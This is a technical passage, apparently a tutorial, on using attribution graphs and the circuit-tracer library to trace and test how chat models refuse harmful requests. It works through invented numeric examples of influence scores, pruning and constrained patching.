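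The amount of computation grows with the number of active features. Hanna and Ameisen limit the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features, and it takes from a few seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter one.

### An invented refusal, worked by hand

The following graph and its numbers are invented. It shows how a model might produce "I" when someone asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It has two token nodes, three features, two error nodes and one logit. The last column gives each edge as a fraction of the total input to its target.

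| Target | Source | Edge | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-mix feature | "bleach" | 3 | 0.500 |
| Toxic-mix feature | "ammonia" | 2 | 0.333 |
| Toxic-mix feature | Error | 1 | 0.167 |
| Harmful-request feature | Toxic-mix feature | 4 | 0.800 |
| Harmful-request feature | "bleach" | 1 | 0.200 |
| Refusal feature | Harmful-request feature | 6 | 0.750 |
| Refusal feature | Error | 2 | 0.250 |
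| Logit "I" | Refusal feature | 5 | 0.625 |
| Logit "I" | Harmful-request feature | 3 | 0.375 |

The preactivations are 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for the toxic-mix feature, 5 for the harmful-request feature and 8 for the refusal feature. No direct edge connects "bleach" to "I", so calculating how much "bleach" contributed to "I" requires combining the paths between them.

Ameisen and colleagues first replace each edge with its absolute value, then divide by the target's total so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The resulting shares form a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ gives that of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix $B$ adds them up:

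$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because the graph has no loops, so paths cannot continue forever. The row of $B$ for the logit contains every node's influence on it. If the graph has several logits, the researcher averages their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

In a graph this small, it is easier to work backwards from the logit, which has an influence of 1. For any other node, we multiply its share in each target it feeds into by that target's influence, then add the results.

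- Refusal: 0.625
- Harmful-request: 0.375 + (0.750 × 0.625) = 0.844
- Toxic-mix: 0.800 × 0.844 = 0.675
- "bleach": (0.500 × 0.675) + (0.200 × 0.844) = 0.506
- "ammonia": 0.333 × 0.675 = 0.225
- The two error nodes: (0.167 × 0.675) + (0.250 × 0.625) = 0.269

The figure for "bleach" combines four paths. The longest passes through all three features and has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.188. The shortest goes through the harmful-request feature straight to the logit, with a strength of 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075. The other two contribute 0.150 and 0.094.

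A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk backwards from "I" passes through it, if each step chooses an input with probability equal to its share. The walk passes through the harmful-request feature 84.4% of the time. One walk can pass through several nodes, so the influences of all nodes don't have to add up to 1. But every walk ends at a token or an error node, so the influences of those nodes add up to 1 (0.506 + 0.225 + 0.269).

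### Two scores for how much a graph explains

The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output through features. In the invented graph it is 0.506 + 0.225 = 0.731. The other 26.9% of backward walks end at an error node, so the researcher learns nothing about what came before it.

The completeness score is more lenient. It measures what fraction of each node's input comes from features and tokens instead of errors, then averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence. Here the logit and harmful-request feature have no error input, the toxic-mix feature is five-sixths explained and the refusal feature is three-quarters explained:

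$$\frac{(1 \times 1) + (0.844 \times 1) + (0.675 \times \tfrac{5}{6}) + (0.625 \times \tfrac{3}{4})}{1 + 0.844 + 0.675 + 0.625} \approx 0.91$$

The completeness score is the proportion of steps in the random walk that land on a feature or token rather than an error node. The replacement score is the proportion of walks that reach a token. The scores differ because a single error node ends a walk. The replacement score matters more for finding where a refusal started.

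Both scores can also be computed for a hand-picked part of the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Neuronpedia's versions, which treat a feature as explained only if the researcher has grouped it. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified diagrams in their paper. These diagrams often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one for "this is a math problem", so a high score for a full graph doesn't apply to a diagram drawn from it.

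A high replacement score doesn't guarantee that the graph shows the right mechanism either. The CLT trained on the hand-built XOR network reproduced the network's outputs perfectly but skipped the second step of the computation. A graph built from that CLT would have almost no error and a replacement score close to 1.

### What absolute values and shares leave out

Suppose the invented graph also had a feature for household cleaning advice, activated by "bleach", with an edge of −4 into the refusal feature. This edge would lower the refusal feature's preactivation from 8 to 4, making refusal less likely. But the influence calculation uses the absolute values of the inputs, which are 6, 2 and 4, so the cleaning feature would get a third of the total. Its influence on "I" would be 0.333 × 0.625 = 0.208, while that of "ammonia" would drop to 0.183. A feature that opposes the refusal would therefore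 rank above a word that helps cause it.

The influence of "bleach" would rise from 0.506 to 0.621, even though the new path works against the output. The replacement score would also rise, to 0.804. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead, but the cleaning feature would then have no influence. The original edges keep their signs, so it is best to use influence to find important nodes and then check the signs along each path. Two negative edges in a row make a positive path, as when one feature suppresses another that would have suppressed the refusal.

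By default, only active features have nodes, so some suppression does not appear in the graph. If a jailbreak completely suppresses a harmful-request feature, the graph of the model's reply will not contain that feature. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when studying "can't answer" features, which known names switch off. They found the missing features by pairing a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name and looking for features active in at least one of the two.

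Dividing by each node's total also hides thresholds. Suppose the toxic-mix feature becomes active only when its preactivation exceeds 4.5. Without "ammonia", its preactivation would be 4, so the feature would switch off and the harmful-request feature's preactivation would fall from 5 to 1. Yet "ammonia" has an influence of only 0.225, less than half that of "bleach". Influence divides up the input present on this prompt and does not predict what would happen if part of it were missing. This matters for any refusal that depends on a combination of harmless words. Still, on a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that influence predicted the effect of removing a feature better than direct edges or activation did.

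A node unrelated to refusal can also have a large influence on "I". Hanna and Ameisen saw something similar when Qwen-3 models had to choose between "a" and "an" before a noun. Features for the upcoming noun accounted for only a small part of the total influence, even when they changed the choice. The researchers suggest that much of the rest came from features that promoted both articles. In a refusal graph, features that mark the start of an assistant's reply could account for a similar share of the influence.

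### Pruning

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the least influential parts in two steps, with default thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges.

The first step ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest until their combined influence reaches 80% of the total. In the invented graph, the influences add up to 3.14. The harmful-request, toxic-mix and refusal features account for 68% of this, and adding "bleach" brings the share to 84%. The algorithm keeps those four and the logit, and drops "ammonia" and both error nodes. Hanna and Ameisen describe the rule this way, but the pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues stops just before crossing the threshold, so it would also drop "bleach".

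The second step scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, then keeps the strongest edges until they account for 98% of the total score. It removes nothing here, because even the weakest edge accounts for more than 2%. In a large graph, this step makes a bigger difference than the first. Ameisen and colleagues report that the default settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500.

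The pruned example is misleading because it makes "bleach" alone appear to activate the toxic-mix feature, when the reason for the refusal is the combination with "ammonia". One remedy is to exempt some kinds of node from pruning. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image-generating diffusion model, prunes with the same two thresholds but always keeps the error nodes. Exempting the tokens in the same way would keep "ammonia" in the graph.

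Pruning can also make a graph look more complete than it is. In the example, it removes both error nodes, so every remaining input comes from a feature or a token, and recalculating the scores on the pruned graph would give perfect results. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by counting everything they prune as error. With this method, the example's replacement score falls from 0.731 to 0.506 and its completeness score from 0.91 to 0.84.

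Ameisen and colleagues show the tradeoff on a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with an acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, while pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, because the nodes removed at that stage contribute much more. The researchers chose the default by hand as a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable, and they describe the choice as arbitrary.

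A pruning threshold that suits a single diagram may be too strict for comparing two refusals. A feature that is active on both a weapons request and a fraud request might narrowly survive pruning in the first graph and narrowly fall below the threshold in the second. Checking the unpruned graphs too helps avoid undercounting shared features.

Longer prompts remain difficult because the number of nodes grows with every token. *Probe Prompting* starts with 600 to 5,000 features per graph and keeps the 200 to 700 that account for 95% of the influence, a looser threshold than the default 80%. It then groups those into 30 to 50 units. Ameisen and colleagues can also build the graph outwards from the logit, always expanding the most influential nodes found so far, and stop at a chosen size. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026)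 uses features that describe the average activity over a whole turn of a conversation, so the graph grows with the number of turns instead of tokens. This could help with refusals in long conversations, but it would make it harder to tell which words triggered them.

### Scores on real graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT and a set of PLTs, each with 10 million features in total, on their 18-layer model. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output was 2.3 edges long with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. The average in the invented refusal graph is 3.3.

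They give both scores for another prompt, a phrase from patent documents that ends in "telephone":

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |

At each step, the two kinds of transcoder explain almost the same fraction of the input. The large gap in replacement scores probably comes from path length, since a longer path has more chances to hit an error. As a rough check, if 80% of walks avoid an error at each step with the CLTs, then $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of them avoid one over 2.3 steps. For the PLTs, the same calculation gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both results are close to the measured scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt and the match may be partly luck.

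The CLT's advantage therefore depends on its shorter paths, some of which may be the shortcuts that critics of CLTs have identified. If the model takes several steps to reach a refusal, a PLT graph might represent them more accurately despite its lower replacement score. But paths traced back from the refusal in that graph would also be more likely to end before reaching the request.

These numbers come from ordinary text, not refusals, and the 18-layer model had no chat training. A refusal graph needs its own scores, especially if the transcoder was trained on few harmful requests.

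### When the trace ends in errors

The scrambled malware request that Ameisen and colleagues traced is an extreme example. Refusal-related features were active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but the trace back to the user's message ended almost entirely in error nodes.

Claude's own MLPs evidently still extracted enough meaning to trigger a refusal. The CLT had no suitable features for that part of the computation, so its result ended up in the error terms. The local replacement model still matched Claude's output exactly, because the error terms always add back the difference between the MLPs' outputs and the CLT's reconstruction of them.

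The same failure in the invented graph would replace every edge from "bleach" and "ammonia" with an edge from an error node. The replacement score would drop from 0.731 to zero, but completeness would fall only from 0.91 to 0.68. The later half of the graph would look the same, with the toxic-mix feature leading to the harmful-request feature, then to refusal and "I".

A graph like this can't show whether the refusal had its own upstream features or shared them with other harm domains. Disguised requests are common in jailbreak attempts. If a set of cybercrime prompts contains more of them than a set of fraud prompts, the cybercrime graphs will have fewer identifiable features near the request. The two domains would then appear to have less in common, for a reason unrelated to how the model refuses. Comparing the two sets' replacement scores first would reveal the problem.

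## Running circuit-tracer on a refused request

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer as Anthropic fellows, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release on 29 May, along with Decode Research's web version on Neuronpedia.

Circuit-tracer computes an attribution graph for a prompt and displays it in a browser, where the researcher can label and group features. The researcher can also change features' activations to check whether the graph is right. Earlier open-source tools could handle models with at most 2 billion parameters, according to Hanna and colleagues, while circuit-tracer works on models with up to 14 billion. Earlier work also required a dataset and a metric, but circuit-tracer needs only one prompt, so a researcher can trace a single odd refusal directly.

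The official repository is decoderesearch/circuit-tracer on GitHub. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced version 0.2.0, which added support for CLTs and used less memory. Version 0.3.1 followed in January 2026. Version 0.5.0 on PyPI comes from a third-party fork and is not an official release.

### Which models it can trace

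The fork's package page, which credits Hanna and colleagues for the library, lists these ready-made transcoders:

| Model | Parameters | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Yes | Two sets, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 14B | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | No | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Yes, for base and instruction-tuned versions | No |

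Gemma 3 is the most convenient choice for tracing refusals because the Gemma Scope 2 collection includes transcoders matched to its chat models, such as the set for the 4-billion-parameter version in Neuronpedia's *24-gemmascope-2-transcoder-262k*. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that every SAE trained on a base model also has a counterpart fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned model. Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS are chat models too, but they usually reason before answering, which makes the decision to refuse harder to locate.

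One of the library's demonstrations pairs the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with transcoders trained on the base model. *CodeCircuit* (2026) also traced the instruction-tuned model with Gemma Scope transcoders, to study whether generated code was correct. This pairing is riskier for studying refusals, because transcoders trained on ordinary web text tend to lack the features that matter most for refusal.

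Researchers can also supply their own transcoders by uploading the weights, a file specifying where each transcoder reads and writes, and the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Someone could therefore train a transcoder on refused requests and use it in the same interface.

The library can use two backends, which run the model and give access to its activations. The default, TransformerLens, is faster and uses less memory but supports only certain model families. Gemma 3 requires the other, NNSight. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that with NNSight the library can trace any model in the widely used Transformers collection if the user writes a simple mapping of the model's parts. The package page still lists this backend as experimental.

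A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. This keeps total memory use close to that of the model alone. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The free cards on Google Colab, a service for running Python in a browser, match the 15 GB figure. NNSight can't move parts of the model off the card during attribution, so Gemma 3 may need more memory than expected for its size.

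### Preparing the request

The request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia is a good first example because it is mild and the reason for refusing it is easy to state. Claude refuses it, but a small open model may write the advertisement, so the researcher has to check that the model refuses before tracing it.

The first step is to apply the chat template. Gemma's template opens the reply with a marker and the word "model". The prompt should end there, because the library traces the prediction made at the last position. Without the template, the library would still produce a graph, but the graph would show the model continuing a document instead of answering a user. Printing the tokens helps catch a duplicate start-of-text token, since the template and the tokenizer can each add one.

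The second step is to generate several full replies and read them. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chat models on social-media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 18.9%. Most of the other six, which included Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS models, almost always engaged. Engaging was often the right response, since the posts did not ask for harmful help. But a researcher who chose one as an example of a self-harm refusal and traced it in Gemma 3 would probably get a graph of a supportive reply.

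Goel and colleagues also distinguish explicit refusals from deferrals, where the model refers the person elsewhere instead of responding to the prompt. The two are likely to begin with different words, so their first-token graphs may differ even if the model classified the request the same way. A request that the model explicitly refuses every time is the simplest choice for a first trace.

The third step is to write a harmless version of the prompt, such as a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach alone, and record the probabilities for the first token of the response to each prompt. The harmless version shows how the model begins when it complies, which helps in choosing what the graph should explain.

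### The run and its defaults

With the templated request stored in `prompt` and the name of the transcoder set in `transcoders`, the run is short:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute
from circuit_tracer.utils import create_graph_files

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained(
    "google/gemma-3-4b-it", transcoders, backend="nnsight")
graph = attribute(model=model, prompt=prompt)
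graph.to_pt("bleach_ammonia.pt")
create_graph_files(
    graph_or_path=graph, slug="bleach-ammonia",
    output_path="./graph_files/",
    node_threshold=0.8, edge_threshold=0.98)
```

The `attribute` call computes the graph, the next line saves it in full, and the last call prunes it for display.

By default, circuit-tracer includes the most likely output tokens until they cover 95% of the probability or there are ten of them. This matters when the model is less certain. If it gives "I" a probability of 0.60, "Sorry" 0.20 and "Here" 0.16, the graph has three outputs. "Here" would begin the advertisement, so features that promote the advertisement appear among those that promote the refusal. Such a graph explains the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't isolate the refusal.

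The limit of 7,500 feature nodes keeps the computation manageable. Each node needs its own backward pass, and the library runs 256 passes at a time, so 7,500 nodes take 30 batches. The table of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, from about 56 million possible pairs at 7,500 features to 900 million at 30,000. If about a hundred features are active on each token, a prompt reaches the limit at 75 tokens. The bleach request is well below that, but a long jailbreak prompt could be several times longer. The library would then leave out the features it estimates to be least influential.

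The two pruning thresholds, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, affect only the displayed graph, so a researcher can prune a saved graph again with different thresholds without repeating the attribution. The example in the library paper sets the edge threshold to 0.95, so anyone comparing published graphs needs to check the edge threshold of each one.

A real study may need to change only a few settings. *CodeCircuit*, for example, kept the defaults of ten logits and 95% but raised the limit to 8,192 feature nodes. It cut the batch size to 64 and loaded the model in a 16-bit number format to fit on a single GPU. It also skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

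### Choosing what the graph should explain

The simplest target is the logit of one refusal token, such as "I". The resulting graph shows why "I" was likely, but much of it may be unrelated to harm, because features for the start of an assistant's reply can also have strong edges into "I".

A contrast removes what the refusal and the alternative have in common. The library accepts the difference between two logits as a target. For the bleach request, this could be "I" minus "Here", if "Here" is the model's usual opening for the harmless twin. The softmax's denominator is the same for both tokens, so the difference has a direct meaning:

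$$z_{\text{I}} - z_{\text{Here}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{I}}}{p_{\text{Here}}}$$

The backward pass starts from the unembedding vector of "I" minus that of "Here". Because the graph is linear, each feature's edge into the difference is its edge into "I" minus its edge into "Here". Here is an invented example with three features:

| Feature | Edge into "I" | Edge into "Here" | Edge into the difference |
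|---|---|---|---|
| Start of an assistant's reply | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful request | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Request for an advertisement | −1 | 2 | −3 |

In the graph for "I" alone, the start-of-reply feature has the strongest edge, with five-ninths of the total absolute weight. That feature disappears from the contrast, where the harmful-request feature has the largest share, four-sevenths. The last column sums to 1, so if nothing else contributed, "I" would be $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as "Here".

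The contrast shows only why the model chose one opening over another. Its weakness is that the result depends on which alternative the researcher picks. For example, "I" minus "Sorry" would compare two ways of refusing and could cancel the features the researcher is looking for.

A third option is to trace a direction in activation space, such as the refusal direction. The graph shows what pushed the model's activations along that direction, regardless of which words came next. This suits comparisons between refusals with different openings. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) used this kind of target with a different attribution method. On 64 harmful prompts, removing the refusal direction at layer 15 lowered the mean log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −4.1. Of 260,956 candidate edges, 699 were enough to reconstruct almost all of the activation along the direction. However, the reconstruction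 started from a model with the direction already removed and, according to the paper, doesn't show how the direction forms from the input without that restriction.

Using the refusal direction as a custom target has two complications. A custom target in circuit-tracer replaces an output logit, which the model computes after its last layer, but researchers usually measure the refusal direction in a middle layer. The direction may therefore need recalculating at the end of the model. It is also an average over many prompts, so it may mix features for noticing harm with features for declining.

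The contrast is usually the best choice for a first trace. The single logit is a reasonable substitute when the model is confident and rarely starts a helpful answer with that token.

### When "I" also begins helpful answers

The token "I" can start either "I cannot help with that" or "I'd be happy to help". In a model that often uses both, a graph of "I" explains why the reply is in the first person and may contain little about refusing. Contrasting "I" with "Here" doesn't solve this, because some compliant replies also start with "I". If "I" is nearly as likely after the harmless twin as after the harmful request, it is a poor target.

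The researcher solves this by tracing at the first token where the two kinds of reply differ. They add "I" to the end of the prompt, after the template tokens that open the model's turn, and trace "cannot" minus "can" at the next position. The right tokens to compare depend on how the tokenizer splits contractions such as "can't" and whether it joins a word to the space before it.

This graph explains why the model continued with a refusal, given that it had already written "I". Part of the decision may have happened at the position that produced "I" and reached the next position through attention. The token "I" is also one of the graph's inputs. If the graph attributes a lot of influence to it, that may only mean that "cannot" often follows "I" in English.

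### When refusals open in several ways

Some models alternate between "I", "Sorry" and other openings. A researcher could trace each one separately, or compare the whole set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of openings that comply. The log-odds between the two sets are not linear in the logits, but their gradient gives a usable direction:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{p_t}{P_{\mathcal{R}}}\,\mathbf{u}_t \;-\; \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{p_t}{P_{\mathcal{C}}}\,\mathbf{u}_t$$

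Here $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, and $P_{\mathcal{R}}$ and $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ are the total probabilities of the sets. In the earlier example, "I" had a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.20, so they would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The token "Here" is alone in its set, so it would get a weight of 1. The direction is accurate only for small changes around the model's actual probabilities, which is enough to find important features but not to predict the effect of a large intervention.

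Separate graphs for "I" and "Sorry" are worth making at least once, because a combined graph could make two different routes to refusal look like one. If both tokens depend on the same upstream features, combining them loses nothing.

Goel and colleagues use circuit-tracer to build graphs for many tokens of each response instead of relying on a single opening. A language model then summarizes the influential features, and they merge these into concepts that recur across responses. This captures refusals that begin late or in unusual ways. But tokens in the middle of a refusal partly follow from the words before them, so the merged graph mixes the decision to refuse with the writing of the refusal. Goel and colleagues describe their graphs as a complement to their interventions, not as causal evidence.

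### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model such as Qwen 3 normally begins its reply with a marker that opens its thoughts, followed by something like "Okay, the user wants". Neither indicates whether the model will refuse, so the first response token is useless as a target, even though the model may already represent the request as harmful.

One solution is to switch off the reasoning, which Qwen 3's chat template allows by inserting an empty thinking block. The first token after that block then begins the answer, as in any other chat model. The result describes the model in its non-reasoning mode, and the model may refuse different requests with reasoning on.

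Another option is to let the model reason, add its thoughts to the prompt, and trace the first token of the final answer. But the thoughts may contain a sentence such as "I should decline this", and the graph could then lead back to the word "decline" without showing why the model wrote it. The researcher would have to trace that word separately, and perhaps earlier words too.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports a related effect in its graphs of why a reasoning model writes "Wait" before changing course. Part of the influence came from earlier words of the same kind in the model's own thoughts, which is consistent with the model partly repeating a pattern already in the text. A refusal that follows several remarks expressing doubt about safety might look similar.

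The length of the reasoning is also a practical obstacle. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt with 300 tokens of reasoning has at least 30,000 features, so the default limit would keep at most a quarter of them. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it accepted at most 64 tokens, too few for most reasoning. It is more manageable to trace the model with reasoning switched off, and then trace a decisive word within its reasoning, than to build one graph of everything.

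### Reading, labeling and saving the graph

One pane of the display shows the whole pruned graph, and a second lists the strongest inputs and outputs of the node the researcher selects. A third shows the texts that activate the selected feature most strongly, along with the output tokens it promotes and suppresses. For the bleach request, it is easiest to start from the output, select its strongest input, and work backwards towards "bleach" and "ammonia", checking the sign of each edge.

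The researcher collects the features worth keeping in a smaller diagram, the subgraph. In the library's own interface, the researcher pins a node by holding Ctrl or Cmd and clicking it, and groups several by holding G. Researchers call a group of features that play the same role a supernode. For example, features that respond to poisonous fumes might form one supernode, and features that promote "cannot" another. Choosing and grouping features involves judgment, so two researchers may draw different diagrams from the same graph.

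Neuronpedia supplies labels written by a language model, which can save time but suit some features better than others. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a labeling method for features that predict a particular next token. The labeling model receives the texts where a feature is active, the tokens that come immediately afterwards, and the tokens the feature promotes. It labeled one feature "say 8" that an older method had labeled "citation numbers". The method should work well for refusal features, which also promote specific words. Lin warns that it may miss subtle patterns that span longer texts. A harmful-request feature is likely to depend on such a pattern, so its label needs checking by hand.

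The grouping can be partly automated. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* produces supernodes that Neuronpedia can display. On prompts about US state capitals, its groups reached a replacement score of about 0.54 and a completeness score of about 0.83, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Those prompts have clear intermediate steps, such as the name of a state, that are easy to turn into groups, while the steps in a refusal are less obvious in advance.

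A subgraph's URL in the library's interface contains its pins, groups and labels, and code can extract the features from that URL for a later intervention. To make the result reproducible, the researcher should also save the unpruned graph and record the exact templated prompt, transcoder set, target and pruning thresholds.

### Tracing without code on Neuronpedia

On Neuronpedia, anyone can enter a prompt and get an attribution graph in a few seconds. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025, about two weeks after the launch. At first the site offered only the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no chat training and is unsuitable for studying refusals. It has since added Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3.

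The site's "Remix" function reopens the prompt of an existing graph, so a user can delete "and ammonia", generate a second graph and see which features disappear. The replacement and completeness scores under each subgraph show early on whether the trace is mostly error nodes. For Gemma 2 2B, users can switch between PLTs and a CLT on the same prompt, which helps to reveal steps that the CLT may have skipped.

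The site also accepts graphs made elsewhere, so a researcher can run circuit-tracer on a model that the site doesn't offer, then upload the graph to label and share it. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia had moved its hosted circuit tracing from the library to new software of its own. The new software is faster, which allowed the site to host larger models and accept longer prompts.

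### What the library paper measured

Hanna and colleagues tested the library on Gemma 2 2B by reproducing two findings from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude. The first involved a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using the CLT with 2.5 million features, they found a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin" in the graph, and a California feature in the graph for a matching question about Oakland.

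On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. These changes are very large, so the result is better evidence that the features can control the answer than of how much they normally contribute to it.

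The second test used PLTs and a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport. The graph contained separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values throughout the text, the model continued the sentence in English and still wrote about basketball.

Neither test involved a refusal. Hanna and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that case studies of refusals and jailbreaks existed, but nobody had yet used circuits to study them systematically. They also noted that combining graphs of individual prompts into one account of how a model performs a task was still unsolved.

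## Testing a traced refusal by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this model's error nodes guarantee that its output matches the original model's, even with a poor transcoder. A path from "bleach" through a harmful-request feature to "I" is therefore a hypothesis about how the original model refuses. The hypothesis would still need testing with a better transcoder, since the cross-layer transcoder for the hand-built XOR network reproduced every output but skipped a step in the network's computation.

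Changing a feature tests whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this check is partly independent of the transcoder. The transcoder defines the features, but the original model produces the effect, so a transcoder that misrepresents the computation will tend to predict effects that don't appear.

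### Constrained patching

Suppose the graph of the refused bleach-and-ammonia request contains a toxic-mix feature that is inactive when the request mentions only bleach. A researcher can switch the feature on in the harmless version and see whether the model moves towards refusing. Ameisen and colleagues use a method called constrained patching, which has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the harmless prompt and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and feature activations.
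2. Choose a new activation $a'$ to replace the feature's original activation $a$, and a range of layers from the feature's own layer $\ell_s$ to a last layer $\ell_e$. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, calculate the altered MLP output:

$$\mathbf{y}'^{\,\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} + (a' - a)\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$$

3. Run the model again, fixing the MLP outputs in the range at these values and the attention patterns at their recorded values.
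4. Let the MLPs after layer $\ell_e$ respond normally, then measure the later features and the output logits.

The second step calculates all the altered outputs in advance because a CLT feature writes to several layers. If the researcher added the feature's output at each layer during the run, the addition at layer 2 would change the output of the MLP at layer 3, and by then adding the feature's output at layer 3, the researcher would count part of the effect twice. A PLT feature writes to only one layer, so it doesn't have this problem.

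The range has to include most of the feature's output but end before the features whose response the researcher wants to measure. In a prompt where the 18-layer model completes the acronym "DAG", features for the word "Analytics" work mainly through other features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of changing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13. They expected it to shrink if the range extended further, because the patch would overwrite the later features' response.

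In circuit-tracer, the researcher specifies each change as a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new value. The library works on any input, so the researcher doesn't need a graph of the harmless prompt. By default, it uses iterative patching rather than constrained patching, recalculating features within the range of layers as the change spreads. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing graphs because repeatedly encoding and decoding features can compound errors. Hanna and colleagues also used constrained patching in their Dallas test, over layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the altered features to have an effect.

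### Which effects count as evidence

The invented refusal graph from earlier gives a concrete prediction. Suppose the harmless version has the same connections and error terms, and each feature's activation equals its preactivation. The toxic-mix feature is initially off, and the researcher raises it to 6, its value in the refused version.

| | Toxic-mix at 0 | Toxic-mix at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request feature | 1.0 | 5.0 |
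| Refusal feature | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Logit "I" | 2.6 | 8.0 |

The change in the first row is almost certain to appear because, with attention frozen, the toxic-mix feature's decoder connects to the harmful-request feature's encoder through the same fixed linear weights that define the edge. If the range ends at the layer where the target feature takes its input, the change is guaranteed.

The other two rows are the real test because they depend on the original model's MLPs responding to a stronger harmful-request signal as the graph predicts. If the refusal feature stays near 3.2, either the connection is wrong or another part of the model has compensated.

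Freezing attention keeps the test comparable to the graph, but both then miss effects that come from changes in attention patterns. If the toxic-mix feature causes refusal by changing where later heads attend, constrained patching will not detect it. It therefore makes sense to repeat the intervention without freezing attention and read the full response.

Studies also differ in how they measure an intervention's effect. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) applies a related technique, causal tracing, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scores the result by the cross-entropy of "I'm sorry", which falls as that opening becomes more likely. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* adds a classifier that labels freely generated responses as refusals or not.

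### Steering factors

A steering factor $M$ multiplies a feature's original activation. A factor of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses its contribution. Multiplication can't switch on an inactive feature, so the researcher has to set its activation directly.

Ameisen and colleagues often had to multiply a feature's activation by a negative factor to change the model's prediction, although removing the feature would have been the more natural test. In the acronym prompt, reversing a feature for saying "A" in second position had only a minor effect on the output, while a factor of −5 had a visible effect. When they switched on absent features, they often set them well above their typical activations. They suspect that such large changes are necessary because the interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

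In a linear graph, multiplying a feature's activation by $M$ changes its direct contribution by $M-1$ times the original amount. A factor of −5 therefore subtracts six times what the feature normally adds. If the output changes only under an intervention this strong, the feature can influence the answer, but its normal contribution may matter little.

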